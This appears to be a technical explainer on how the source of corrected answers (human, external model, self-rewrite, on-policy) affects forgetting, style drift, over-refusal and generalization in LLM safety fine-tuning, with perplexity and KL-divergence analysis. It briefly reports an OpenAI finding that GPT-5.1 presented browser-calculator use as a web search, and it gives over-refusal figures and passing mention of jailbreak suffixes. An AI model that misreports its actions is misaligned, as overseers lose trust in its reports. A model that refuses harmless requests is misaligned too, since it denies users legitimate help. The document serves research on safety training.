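# On-policy and off-policy replacement responses in safety fine-tuning: effects on forgetting, style and generalization

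## What replacement responses are and who writes them

A replacement response is a corrected answer that a developer substitutes for an unsafe one and then uses to train a chatbot. This training is part of safety fine-tuning, in which developers take a language model that can already hold a conversation and train it to stop giving harmful answers. The corrected answer can come from a person, another language model, or the model being trained. The choice of source affects cost and convenience, as well as how much of its earlier ability the model keeps, how its writing changes, and how far the new behaviour extends beyond the training examples.

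A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The word comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

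### From a flagged conversation to a training example

When a user, a tester or an automatic classifier flags an answer as unsafe, the developer keeps the conversation up to that point and replaces the answer with a better one. The conversation is the prompt, and the better answer is the target, the text that training will make more probable. Developers collect many such pairs, usually add harmless questions with ordinary helpful answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything, and fine-tune on the mixture.

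OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a similar practice for conversations about psychosis, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company used data from real conversations to find where risks arose, consulted more than 170 clinicians, and trained the model further. Some of the clinicians wrote ideal responses to mental-health prompts, but OpenAI does not state whether these served directly as training targets. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes other remedies the company may use for flagged outputs, such as updating its reward models, which score answers during training, or adjusting the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives. Published research shows the practice more clearly. According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), the UnsafeChain dataset pairs hard prompts that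 had first drawn unsafe outputs with corrected answers.

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train on such pairs, minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the conversation, $y$ is the target, $y_t$ is the target's token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the target before that token, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The loss for one example is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the target's tokens. A token that the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

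One update works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it, which makes the target a little more probable. Less probable tokens get a bigger push. The push acts on the raw score behind each token's probability, and its size is one minus that probability, so the token at 0.01 gets about ten times the push of the token at 0.9. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the same effect, with the model moving towards each token in proportion to how unlikely it was to produce that token itself.

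The formula does not include the unsafe answer, which was used to find the prompt. Training lowers that answer's probability only indirectly, by raising the probability of the replacement. The formula also weights every token of the replacement equally, so the words that decline the request count no more than punctuation or phrasing. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, criticize the loss for giving no special weight to the few early tokens at which a model commits to complying or refusing.

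### Five sources for one correction

In an invented example, a user writes that the neighbour's dog barks all night and asks what to put in a treat to make it stop for good. The chatbot answers with a list of poisons, and a reviewer flags the answer.

The reviewer can write the correction by hand: "I won't help you hurt the dog. Write down when it barks for a week, show your neighbour, and call the council if nothing changes." The correction then reflects the judgement of a person who knows what a good answer is, but it also carries that person's phrasing, which may be nothing like the chatbot's.

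A stronger model can write the replacement response instead of a person. It receives the same conversation and produces, say, a paragraph on animal cruelty followed by a bulleted list of lawful options. This scales far better than human writing. The SafeChain dataset contains about 40,000 safe answers, with reasoning, from a 70-billion-parameter model, and researchers have used it to train much smaller models.

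A developer who already has the reviewer's answer can ask the chatbot to rewrite it in its own words. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method. Its template presents the original text as a "reference answer" and asks the model to write its own response using that answer as a guide. In the dog example, the rewritten answer might keep the week's log and the call to the council but open with sympathy about lost sleep and give the advice in numbered steps, because that is how this chatbot usually writes.

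Refusal steering needs no reference answer. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) take a frozen copy of the model (its parameters are not updated) and place an instruction before the user's message: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." They sample the copy's answer and keep it if a safety guard, a classifier that labels responses safe or unsafe, accepts it. They then train the model on the user's message and the accepted answer, without the instruction. The method assumes that a model that complies with harmful requests can still recognise them as harmful when told that they are.

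Finally, the developer can let the current model attempt the question unaided and correct the attempt during training. The model might begin with "Sure, here are". In the method of Fu and colleagues, a frozen copy of the model reads the same tokens along with a safety instruction that the current model doesn't see, and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. At the first position, the copy might give most of the probability to the opening of a refusal. Training then moves the current model's probabilities towards the copy's by reducing the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses the same arrangement, with a written safety policy as the copy's private text. The correction consists of probabilities attached to the model's own attempt, and no corrected answer about the dog is ever written, so the term "replacement response"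 fits only loosely.

### On-policy, off-policy and off-model

In the strict sense, training is on-policy when the current model writes the responses during training, without guiding text. Training on any other responses is off-policy. Off-model text is off-policy text written by a different model. Self-written targets come from a frozen copy of the model being trained, with or without guiding text.

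| Source of the correction | What it starts from | Kind of text | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | The conversation | Externally written | Off-policy |
| Another model | The conversation | Externally written, off-model | Off-policy |
| Trained model, rewriting | The conversation and the reviewer's answer | Self-written | Off-policy |
| Trained model, refusal steering | The conversation and an instruction to refuse | Self-written | Off-policy |
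| Current model's own attempt | The conversation alone | Fresh output, scored token by token | On-policy |

Authors differ on which responses count as off-policy. Thinking Machines define off-policy training as imitation of outputs from an external source, which appears to exclude a model's own stored answers. Fu and colleagues count fixed self-generated answers as off-policy, along with human and external ones. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) prefer the term "off-model" because a student's rewrite of another model's answer would normally count as off-policy, but training on such rewrites preserved the student's abilities in their experiments.

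In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, researchers told several models to talk like a pirate, then trained each model on its own pirate answers with the instruction removed. These targets were off-policy, since no model talks like that unprompted, but they were not off-model, since each model wrote its own. The training caused little or no loss of ability, except on IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions and penalises some features of pirate talk.

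A self-written answer can be off-policy for two reasons, the first of which is the guiding prompt. Suppose that out of 100 unguided answers to the dog question, 70 list poisons, 20 decline and suggest ways to deal with the noise, and 10 refuse flatly. Under the instruction to refuse, 5 are unsafe, 25 suggest alternatives and 70 refuse flatly. After the safety guard removes the unsafe answers, two thirds of the remaining unguided answers suggest alternatives, compared with about a quarter of the guided ones. Although the same model wrote both sets, the guided set teaches it to decline more curtly than it would have without the instruction. Lee and colleagues prove that the mix of safe answers stays the same only if the instruction multiplies the probability of each safe answer by the same factor. Developers could avoid the distortion by sampling without the instruction and keeping the safe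 answers, but a model that mostly complies produces few of them.

Guidance can also leak into on-policy training through the copy that scores the attempts. *EOPSA* (2026) warns that private instructions cause "severe stylistic shifts" in the copy's probabilities, so part of the correction concerns wording rather than safety. The training is still on-policy, because that depends on where the attempt comes from and not on the source of the correction.

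The other reason is that a stored answer comes from the model as it was when the answer was sampled, and every update moves the model away from that point. Thinking Machines sampled answers from Qwen3-32B to a broad set of chat prompts, with no guiding text, and fine-tuned the same model on them. Averaged over unlimited samples, the first update should be zero, because the targets follow the model's own probabilities. But instruction-following performance fell at every practical learning rate they tried. Their tentative explanation is that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so training on the first batch shifts the model a little, and the stored answers then come from an earlier version of it.

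The same problem is worse in logs of real conversations, since the model that wrote them may be several versions old. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company estimates a new model's behavior. It takes recent conversations, deletes the older model's reply and has the new model generate a fresh one. OpenAI found that this would have exposed a new fault in GPT-5.1 before release, in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator but presented the action as a web search. OpenAI presents this as an evaluation method, not a way to make training data, but changes between models matter for training too. A good answer from last year's logs is off-policy for this year's model, and a flagged answer may record a mistake that the current model no longer makes, so the developer should sample the current model before paying anyone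 to write a correction.

### Three outcomes that can come apart

Developers judge a set of replacements first by whether the model stops giving the unsafe answers. Three further outcomes depend on who wrote the replacements. Forgetting is the loss of abilities or behaviour the model had before, such as solving certain mathematics problems. Style drift is an unintended change in wording, format, length or manner of reasoning. For example, a chatbot trained on the reviewer's three curt sentences may become curt about recipes too. Breadth is how far the trained behaviour extends to situations unlike the examples. After training on the dog example, a developer would want the model to decline to help somebody sabotage the neighbour's car, but still to answer a worried owner who asks which foods are toxic to dogs. Refusing harmless requests like the owner's is called over-refusal.

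A set of replacement responses can do well on one of forgetting, style and generalization but badly on another, because each depends on different features of the text, while the loss applies to the whole text. A response can be improbable under the model because of its decision, which the developer wants the model to learn, or because of its phrasing, which the developer may not want it to learn. Generalization also depends on which prompts are in the set and whether the responses give reasons that apply to new cases.

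Lee and colleagues compared several sets of replacement responses on Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model. Before safety training, the model gave harmful answers to 66% of the requests in one test and refused 5% of the harmless prompts in another. Training on short templated refusals (DirectRefusal) cut harmful answers to 12% but raised refusals of harmless prompts to 84%. Training on SafeChain's long answers from an external model eliminated refusals of harmless prompts but raised harmful answers to 73%. Average reasoning scores fell from 45 to about 40 in both cases. On the larger Qwen3-4B, the reasoning loss almost vanished, but the model trained on templated refusals still refused 32% of the harmless prompts. A set that causes little forgetting can therefore still make a model refuse far too many harmless prompts.

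These two datasets differ in length and content as well as in authorship. De la Fuente and Conmy controlled for more of these differences. They started from the same GPT-4.1 answers and had either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrite them to bring out the reasons behind one of two traits, self-preservation or concern about animal welfare. Training on GPT-4.1's rewrites produced the stronger trait on test prompts outside the training set, while training on the student's own rewrites preserved more of its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Neither trait is a refusal of harmful requests, so the result bears on safety fine-tuning only by analogy.

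## How the distance between a target and the model is measured

Before training, a developer can measure how far each candidate replacement for an unsafe answer is from the model. Running a text through the model once gives the probability of every token in it, and the usual measures start from those probabilities. Perplexity scores a text, or a set of texts, under a model. KL divergence compares two distributions over texts, such as a writer's and the model's.

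### Log-probability and perplexity

A token's surprisal is its negative log-probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The training loss adds up the surprisal of every token in the target.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a conversation $x$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

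A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. If it gave every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step.

*TuneAhead* (2026), which describes a method for predicting fine-tuning results early, computes the perplexity of a whole dataset under the frozen base model. It treats high perplexity as a sign that the data differ from the model's pretraining text and that training will take longer to converge. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) provides some evidence for using perplexity this way. It reports that in many tasks and models, datasets with lower perplexity under the base model gave better results after fine-tuning. Perplexity was a better predictor than text length or topic similarity to the test.

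Lee and colleagues measured the perplexity of several safety training sets under the frozen model before training it on them. For Qwen3-1.7B, the answers that the model had written itself under refusal steering had a perplexity of 1.55. The answers in STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples with reasoning written by a larger model, had a perplexity of 7.35. The geometric mean token probability was therefore about 0.65 for the self-written answers and 0.14 for STAR-1's.

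### KL divergence

Perplexity depends only on the text and the model. KL divergence also depends on how often the writer would produce each response. Suppose the chatbot from the dog example can respond in only three ways. It complies with probability 0.90, refuses in wording A with probability 0.08, and refuses in wording B with probability 0.02. A human writer never complies, and refuses in wording A with probability 0.10 and in wording B with probability 0.90.

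| Response | Model | Writer | Model's safe answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses in wording A | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Refuses in wording B | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

If $r$ is the writer's distribution and $p$ is the model's, the KL divergence from the writer to the model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = \sum_y r(y)\log\frac{r(y)}{p(y)}$$

For each response, the logarithm measures how much more often the writer produces it than the model does. The sum weights each logarithm by how often the writer produces that response. Wording A contributes 0.10 × log(0.10/0.08), or about 0.02, and wording B contributes 0.90 × log(0.90/0.02), or about 3.43, for a total of about 3.45 nats. The sum would be zero if the two distributions were identical.

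Swapping the two distributions changes the result because the weights then come from the model. The model complies 90% of the time and the writer never does, so the reversed divergence is infinite. *Features as Rewards* (2026) measures both directions between a trained model and its base model, using the base model's weights on the base model's texts and the trained model's weights on the trained model's texts. For fixed targets, the writer's distribution naturally comes first, since the training examples are drawn from it. Supervised fine-tuning on unlimited examples would minimise the divergence in this direction.

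Real answers are too numerous to list in a table, but *Sparse but Critical* (2026) shows that the divergence between two models over whole responses can be broken down by token. One computes the divergence between their next-token distributions at each position, averages it over texts sampled from the first model, and sums over the positions. This requires the first model's probabilities. A human reviewer provides only the finished text, and a commercial model's probabilities may not be available, which is one reason developers use perplexity instead.

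### The cost of safety and the cost of wording

Some of the 3.45 nats in the example is there because the writer refuses and the model usually complies. Lee and colleagues prove an identity that separates this part from the rest. Let $a$ be the probability that the model's answer is safe, as judged by a fixed filter, and let $p^{+}$ be the distribution of the model's own safe answers, rescaled to add up to one. For any writer who produces only safe answers,

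$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log a + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^{+})$$

The proof replaces $p(y)$ with $a\,p^{+}(y)$ in the definition of the divergence, because the model's probability of each safe answer $y$ is $a$ times its probability under $p^{+}$. Each term then contains $-\log a$ weighted by the writer's probability of $y$. Those probabilities add up to one, so the weighted constants add up to $-\log a$ for any writer.

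In the example, $a$ is 0.10, so the first term is −log 0.10, or about 2.30 nats. Any set of targets that always refuses has to pay at least this much. The second term compares the writer's 10% and 90% with the model's own 80% and 20%:

$$0.10\log\frac{0.10}{0.80} + 0.90\log\frac{0.90}{0.20} \approx -0.21 + 1.35 \approx 1.15$$

The extra 1.15 nats comes from the writer's preference for a wording that the model rarely uses. A writer who used A 80% of the time and B 20% would add nothing. One who always used A would add 0.22 nats, because the model sometimes refuses with B.

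The first term depends heavily on the prompt. It is 0.69 nats when the model already answers safely half of the time, and 6.9 nats when it does so once in a thousand times. It is close to zero on harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues' safety guard rejected 1.07% of Qwen3-0.6B's answers to harmless prompts, and if every prompt had that rejection rate, the first term would be about 0.01 nats. For these prompts, nearly all of the distance between an external answer and the model is avoidable.

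The second term measures wording only loosely, because it covers every difference among safe answers, including whether they offer help with the barking or just refuse. A developer may want some of that difference. If the model's own refusals are curt and the reviewer's are useful, the reviewer's answers will have a higher divergence because they are more useful.

Refusal steering adds to the second term too. In the earlier example, the instruction raised the answers suggesting alternatives from 20 to 25 in 100 and the flat refusals from 10 to 70. This uneven change adds about 0.34 nats to the 1.20 for becoming safe. Lee and colleagues bound this increase by measuring how unevenly the instruction multiplies the probabilities of different safe answers. Here the factors are 1.25 and 7, which gives a bound of 0.55 nats.

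Self-written targets are therefore not guaranteed to be closer to the student than a teacher's. Under refusal steering, their average divergence is lower only when the teacher adds more divergence across harmful and harmless prompts together than steering adds on the harmful ones. A teacher of the same size as the student has no special advantage in this comparison, because the formula does not include model size. Lee and colleagues also caution that the targets' divergence does not by itself determine how the trained model performs.

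### What perplexity leaves out

Entropy is the average surprisal of a writer's text under the writer's own probabilities. It is high for a writer whose text varies a lot and zero for one who always writes the same thing. The average surprisal of a writer's answers under the model equals the writer's entropy plus the KL divergence from the writer to the model. In the example of the two wordings, the average is 3.77 nats, of which 0.33 is entropy and 3.45 is KL divergence (the parts are rounded). Perplexity is computed from the sum, so a low value can mean that the text is close to the model or only that the writer is predictable.

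KL divergence and perplexity can rank sources in opposite orders. Suppose that at some position the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A source that samples from these probabilities has a KL divergence of zero and a perplexity of 2.23. A source that always picks the first token has a higher divergence, 0.36 nats, but a lower perplexity, 1.43.

This affects the comparison with STAR-1. Lee and colleagues sampled the Qwen3 answers at a temperature of 0.6, which shifts probability towards tokens that were already likely, and allowed only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. Both settings make the text more predictable than the model's ordinary output. Some of the gap between 1.55 and 7.35 may therefore reflect the sampling settings, but the gap is large, and the self-written answers are very likely also closer to the model.

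Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it can hide a low probability on the few tokens that matter most. For example, a refusal of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a perplexity of 1.11. If the first token, which commits the model to refusing, has a probability of 0.01 instead, perplexity rises only to 1.16, even though the whole answer is 90 times less probable. The effect is stronger for reasoning models, whose answers can be thousands of tokens long. *TuneAhead* partly corrects for this by recording the standard deviation of the token losses as well as the mean.

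Perplexity also does not separate unfamiliar content from unfamiliar style, since both raise it. In one set of continuations scored for *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a text made up of repetitions and a very simple text had the lowest perplexities, and a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest. A low perplexity does not show that a text is correct either. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that, for a broad class of language models, if a model predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence with very low perplexity that it predicts incorrectly.

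Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, point out that perplexity depends on the exact text, so a target can score badly even if the model would often give the same advice in other words. They also found that step-by-step or redundant answers had low perplexity although the model seldom wrote that way unprompted. Their alternative, self-aligned perplexity, puts one of the model's own answers to a different question into the prompt as an example of style and then scores the target. With Mistral-7B on grade-school maths problems, ordinary perplexity was lower for direct answers from Claude (1.96) than for step-by-step answers (2.09), but training on the step-by-step answers gave higher accuracy (62.7% against 59.2%). Self-aligned perplexity correctly ranked the step-by-step answers first. Across all their tasks,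 choosing answers by self-aligned perplexity gave a small gain of 0.66 percentage points over the best single method of writing answers.

Even if distance could be measured perfectly, minimising it might be a mistake, since a model learns little from a target identical to what it already writes. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, trained five base models on maths solutions from eleven teachers. For Qwen2.5-7B, solutions with an average surprisal of 0.55 nats led to a test score of 47.6, those at 0.65 led to 52.0, and those at 1.36 led to 42.7. Their measure divides the average rank of the target's tokens by their average surprisal, where rank 1 is the model's most probable token. It favours text whose tokens have low probabilities but are still among the model's leading candidates. Averaged over the five models, its absolute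 rank correlation with the training results was 0.86, compared with 0.49 for surprisal alone. The study measured gains in mathematics, not safety or what the models lost, and perplexity is also only weakly linked to such losses.

### Distribution Discriminant Theory

A token can be improbable because it doesn't suit the model or because many different tokens would have suited it equally well. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, try to separate these cases with what they call Distribution Discriminant Theory. They score each token by adding the entropy of the model's next-token distribution to the token's log-probability:

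$$\varphi_t = \log p_t(y_t) + H(p_t), \qquad H(p_t) = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.1. If the model has ten equally likely options, the entropy is 2.30 and the score is zero. If the model instead gives 0.9 to one other token, the entropy is 0.33 and the score is −1.98. The token's surprisal is the same in both cases, but only in the second is it higher than the average for tokens sampled from the model at that position.

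When text is sampled from the model's own probabilities, the score averages zero at every position, however hard the position is to predict. This makes text from another source easier to detect, because variation in difficulty between positions no longer obscures it. Zhang and colleagues prove that this score has the best signal-to-noise ratio of any score made by adding a function of the model's distribution to the log-probability.

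The score still depends partly on the source's entropy. The main text of the paper gives the average score on foreign text as the negative KL divergence, but the derivation in its appendix adds the model's entropy minus the source's. A very predictable source can therefore score above zero. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the writer who always picks the first token scores +0.45 despite its positive divergence. The paper's measurements fit this. Qwen2.5-7B-instruct's own answers averaged 0.012 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.067 at 0.1, where sampling is much more predictable.

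Zhang and colleagues compared dataset answers with answers written by the models themselves, using several models including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found that a small number of very low-scoring tokens accounted for most of the mismatch. Grammar determines most tokens regardless of the writer, and style shows in a few places such as conjunctions and transitions. They based two techniques on the score.

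In-Distribution Fine-Tuning multiplies each token's ordinary loss by the token's probability raised to the power $\exp(-\varphi_t)$, so tokens that fit the model's predictions poorly count for much less. *PriFT* (2026), which uses the technique as a baseline, limits the score $\varphi_t$ to between −1 and 1, so the token that was one of ten equal options gets a weight of 0.1, and the one that contradicted a confident prediction gets about 0.002.

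This could be a serious drawback for safety training. When a model is about to comply and the target refuses, the model confidently predicts a different token from the one that begins the refusal. The technique would then suppress the token the developer most wants the model to learn. Zhang and colleagues tested it mainly on mathematics, and say their work concerns tasks with objectively correct answers. Even there, suppressing too much lowered accuracy. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B only on tokens scoring above a cut-off, average accuracy was 59.1% with a cut-off of −5, but 55.7% with a stricter one of −1 and 52.5% with a looser one of −10.

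Hinted Decoding changes the data instead. It writes a new answer by combining two sets of next-token probabilities from the same model. One copy, the imitator, sees the question, the reference answer and an example of the model's style, while the other sees only the question. At each token the method mixes their log-probabilities:

$$\log p_{\text{mixed}} = (1-\lambda)\log p_{\text{imitator}} + \lambda \log p_{\text{unaided}}$$

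The weight $\lambda$ is the imitator's entropy times a constant $\beta$, limited to between 0 and 1. When the entropy is low, for example at a number the imitator has taken from the reference, the imitator controls the choice. When the entropy is high, often because several phrasings would do, the unaided copy has more influence. Once the reasoning ends, the unaided copy writes the final answer alone, so a mistake in the reasoning tends to produce a wrong final answer, which the developer can detect and discard.

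Raising the constant $\beta$ makes the answers fit the model better but makes fewer of them correct. Zhang and colleagues tested this on questions that Qwen2.5-7B-instruct had failed eight times in a row. With $\beta$ at 0, the imitator wrote everything, and all the answers were correct, with an average score of −0.113. With $\beta$ at 3, accuracy was 95.8% and the score was −0.058. With $\beta$ at 10, the score reached 0.048, within the range of the model's ordinary answers, but accuracy fell to 54.2%. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/24, so the test may have used as few as 24 questions.

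In the main experiment, the same model scored 33.5% on competition mathematics before training. Training on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, lowered the score to 30.1%. Training on the model's own correct answers, with the imitator's rewrites for the questions it got wrong, raised the score to 35.1%, and using Hinted Decoding for those questions instead raised it to 36.6%. The average on two general reasoning tests fell from 61.8% to 59.9% after training on DeepSeek-R1's answers and to 60.3% with Hinted Decoding, so the better-fitting data prevented only a small part of the loss. The appendix gives a much lower competition score, 15.1%, for plain fine-tuning on external answers, so the size of the gap between this training and the other methods is unclear. The preprint claims to surpass DPO and SimPO, two methods that train on pairs of better and worse answers, but the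 abstract of *Towards On-Policy SFT* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning claims only to match them.

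## Rewriting external answers in the model's own words

Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), a rewriting method from Yang and colleagues, can bring a reviewer's correction closer to what the model would write when the two differ mainly in wording. They designed it to teach a chat model new tasks, such as arithmetic and writing function calls, without damaging its other abilities or its earlier safety training.

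### From reference answer to target

The developer puts the prompt and the external answer into Yang and colleagues' template, and the model samples its own version. For arithmetic problems, the template also describes the model as an expert in maths and ends with "Great! Let's think step by step."

For arithmetic, a program then checks the rewrite by extracting its final number and comparing it with the number in the original answer. If they match, the rewrite becomes the target; otherwise, the original answer stays in the training set. Yang and colleagues say they used simple heuristics to check quality, but this comparison is the only one they describe.

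In symbols, let $x$ be the prompt, $y^{\text{ref}}$ the external answer, $\theta_0$ the model's parameters before training, and $\tilde{y}$ the rewrite:

$$\tilde{y} \sim p_{\theta_0}(\,\cdot \mid x,\, y^{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

The target $y'$ is $\tilde{y}$ if the rewrite passes the check and $y^{\text{ref}}$ if it fails. The loss is the ordinary one for supervised fine-tuning. The model has the reference answer in its input when it writes the rewrite but not when it trains, so it learns to produce the rewritten answer from the prompt alone, which is all it will have when people use it.

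In the dog example, the chatbot might rewrite the reviewer's answer as "Losing sleep every night is exhausting, but I can't help with anything that would hurt the dog. Here is what you can do: 1. Keep a log of the barking for a week. 2. Show it to your neighbour. 3. Contact the council if nothing changes."

This answer has no final number to compare, so the developer needs a different check. A safety guard could reject a rewrite that lists poisons, and a person or another model could confirm that the rewrite still includes the log and the council. If the rewrite fails, the developer uses the reviewer's original answer as the target. This gives every prompt an acceptable target, but the model still trains on unfamiliar wording for the prompts where rewriting was hardest.

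The published examples show that rewriting changes more than the wording. One prompt asks for three types of machine learning algorithm. The original answer is a single sentence, and the rewrite is a numbered list that defines each type. For a function call, the model copies the call exactly and adds a paragraph of explanation. Rewriting can also introduce mistakes. In a Python example, the rewrite gives `a[-2]` as the way to get the last two elements of a list, but that expression returns only the second-to-last element.

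### Results on Llama-2-7b-chat

Yang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original parameters fixed. Three of their datasets each cover a single task: GSM8K (grade-school maths), OpenFunctions (function calls) and MagiCoder (code). The other four, Alpaca, Dolly, LIMA and OpenHermes, contain general instructions. For each dataset, they trained one model on the original answers and another on the rewrites, with nearly identical settings.

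They measured safety with harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. For the jailbreak safe rate, they ended each request with an adversarial suffix, a string designed to make a model comply. They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares the model's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the percentage of instructions on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer.

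| Training data | Jailbreak safe rate, original answers | Jailbreak safe rate, rewrites | Win rate, original answers | Win rate, rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 88.85 | 88.85 | 66.04 | 66.04 |
| GSM8K | 54.81 | 65.58 | 23.38 | 66.73 |
| OpenFunctions | 87.31 | 94.42 | 35.49 | 67.66 |
| MagiCoder | 83.65 | 88.65 | 76.52 | 76.09 |
| Alpaca | 52.69 | 86.15 | 27.62 | 65.07 |
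| Dolly | 26.54 | 72.69 | 22.09 | 57.52 |
| LIMA | 58.08 | 78.08 | 41.34 | 59.38 |
| OpenHermes | 61.54 | 87.50 | 65.28 | 72.91 |

(For Dolly, the paper also gives a win rate of 61.60 with rewrites, but that figure matches a second template that the researchers tried.)

Training on the original answers lowered the jailbreak safe rate on every dataset, even though none of the datasets was meant to make the model less safe. Rewriting the answers prevented about a third of this drop on GSM8K and about three quarters of it on Dolly. On GSM8K, it also prevented the entire drop in win rate.

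Style probably affects both measures, along with safety or ability. GSM8K's original solutions are a few terse lines, so a model trained on them may answer everything tersely, and GPT-4 would tend to mark those answers down. The safety test searches answers for keywords. If those are stock refusal phrases, as is usual in such tests, a model that still refuses but words its refusals differently would count as unsafe. Training on unfamiliar text could change the wording in this way, so the test may exaggerate the benefit of rewriting.

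Training on rewrites did not make the model worse at the new task. After training on GSM8K, its accuracy there was 34.4% with rewrites and 31.9% with the original solutions. Training on the original OpenFunctions answers cut GSM8K accuracy from 29.4% to 21.5%, while the rewrites left it at 29.1%. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama-2-13b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they trained Llama-2-7b-chat on GSM8K by updating all its parameters instead of using LoRA, the jailbreak safe rate was 37.31 with original answers and 63.46 with rewrites.

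Rewriting helped least with code. After training on MagiCoder, the score on HumanEval, a programming test, was 18.9% with the original answers and 18.3% with rewrites, and the win rates were almost equal. Accuracy on function calls fell from 19.6% to 3.6% with the original answers and to 8.0% with rewrites. Neither kind of training changed general knowledge scores much, so there was little loss for rewriting to prevent.

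Yang and colleagues varied the proportion of original answers they replaced with rewrites. As the proportion rose, the model's parameters changed less during fine-tuning, its answers to AdvBench requests stayed closer to those it gave before fine-tuning, and its scores for maths, safety and helpfulness improved. This supports their explanation that the distance between the data and the model causes the losses. However, the AdvBench evidence is partly circular. The model refused nearly all of these requests before fine-tuning, so if it stops refusing, its answers will differ from its earlier ones whatever the cause. The parameter changes do not have this problem, but the rewrites also differed from the original answers in length and format, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the answers' probability under the model.

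A separate experiment in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) supports the same conclusion. A model trained on its own answers to the questions in Dolly and Alpaca was much less harmful than one trained on the datasets' answers. With the self-written Dolly answers, safety improved after the first pass through the data, but with enough further training it ended slightly below its starting level.

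The main limit of all this evidence is that the training data consisted of ordinary tasks. Yang and colleagues measured safety as a side effect and never trained on corrected unsafe answers. Llama-2-7b-chat refused 99.81% of the AdvBench requests without suffixes before training, so the experiments show how well existing safety behaviour survives unrelated training, not how well a model learns new safety behaviour from rewrites.

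Rewriting may also reduce the distance less for corrected unsafe answers than for arithmetic, because it cannot remove the part that comes from the refusal itself. That part was 2.30 of the 3.45 nats in the earlier example.

### Do the answers have to be the model's own?

OpenHermes consists mostly of text that GPT-4 generated, and training on its original answers barely lowered the win rate, so text from another language model may be close enough to the trained model's own. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) had already studied this question in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13b-chat on up to 1,000 questions from each of five maths, coding and commonsense datasets, with answers from people, GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

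Mistral-7B scored 41.3% on GSM8K before training. Training on the human solutions raised this to 43.4%, and training on GPT-4's solutions raised it to 59.7%. The source also affected performance on other tasks. Training on human explanations for commonsense questions lowered Mistral-7B's GSM8K score to 25.8%, while training on GPT-4's explanations raised it to 46.2%. The advantage was smaller for Llama-2-13b-chat on code, where the three sources gave scores within two points of each other.

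The result may be due to GPT-4 writing better solutions than people do, but greater detail alone does not explain it. Mistral-7B scored 23.9% after training on algebra solutions that GPT-4 was asked to make longer and step-by-step, compared with 30.2% after training on the shorter solutions GPT-4 wrote without that instruction.

To test wording more directly, they had GPT-4 and Claude write an answer and then paraphrase it, and divided the versions into a low-perplexity set and a high-perplexity set. Training on the low-perplexity set gave the higher score in all 12 comparisons. For example, Mistral-7B scored 30.3% on algebra after training on a set of GPT-4's answers with a perplexity of 2.10, and 23.1% after training on a paraphrased set with a perplexity of 4.66. This is better evidence for the effect of wording than a comparison between human and model answers, provided the paraphrases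 were equally clear and correct.

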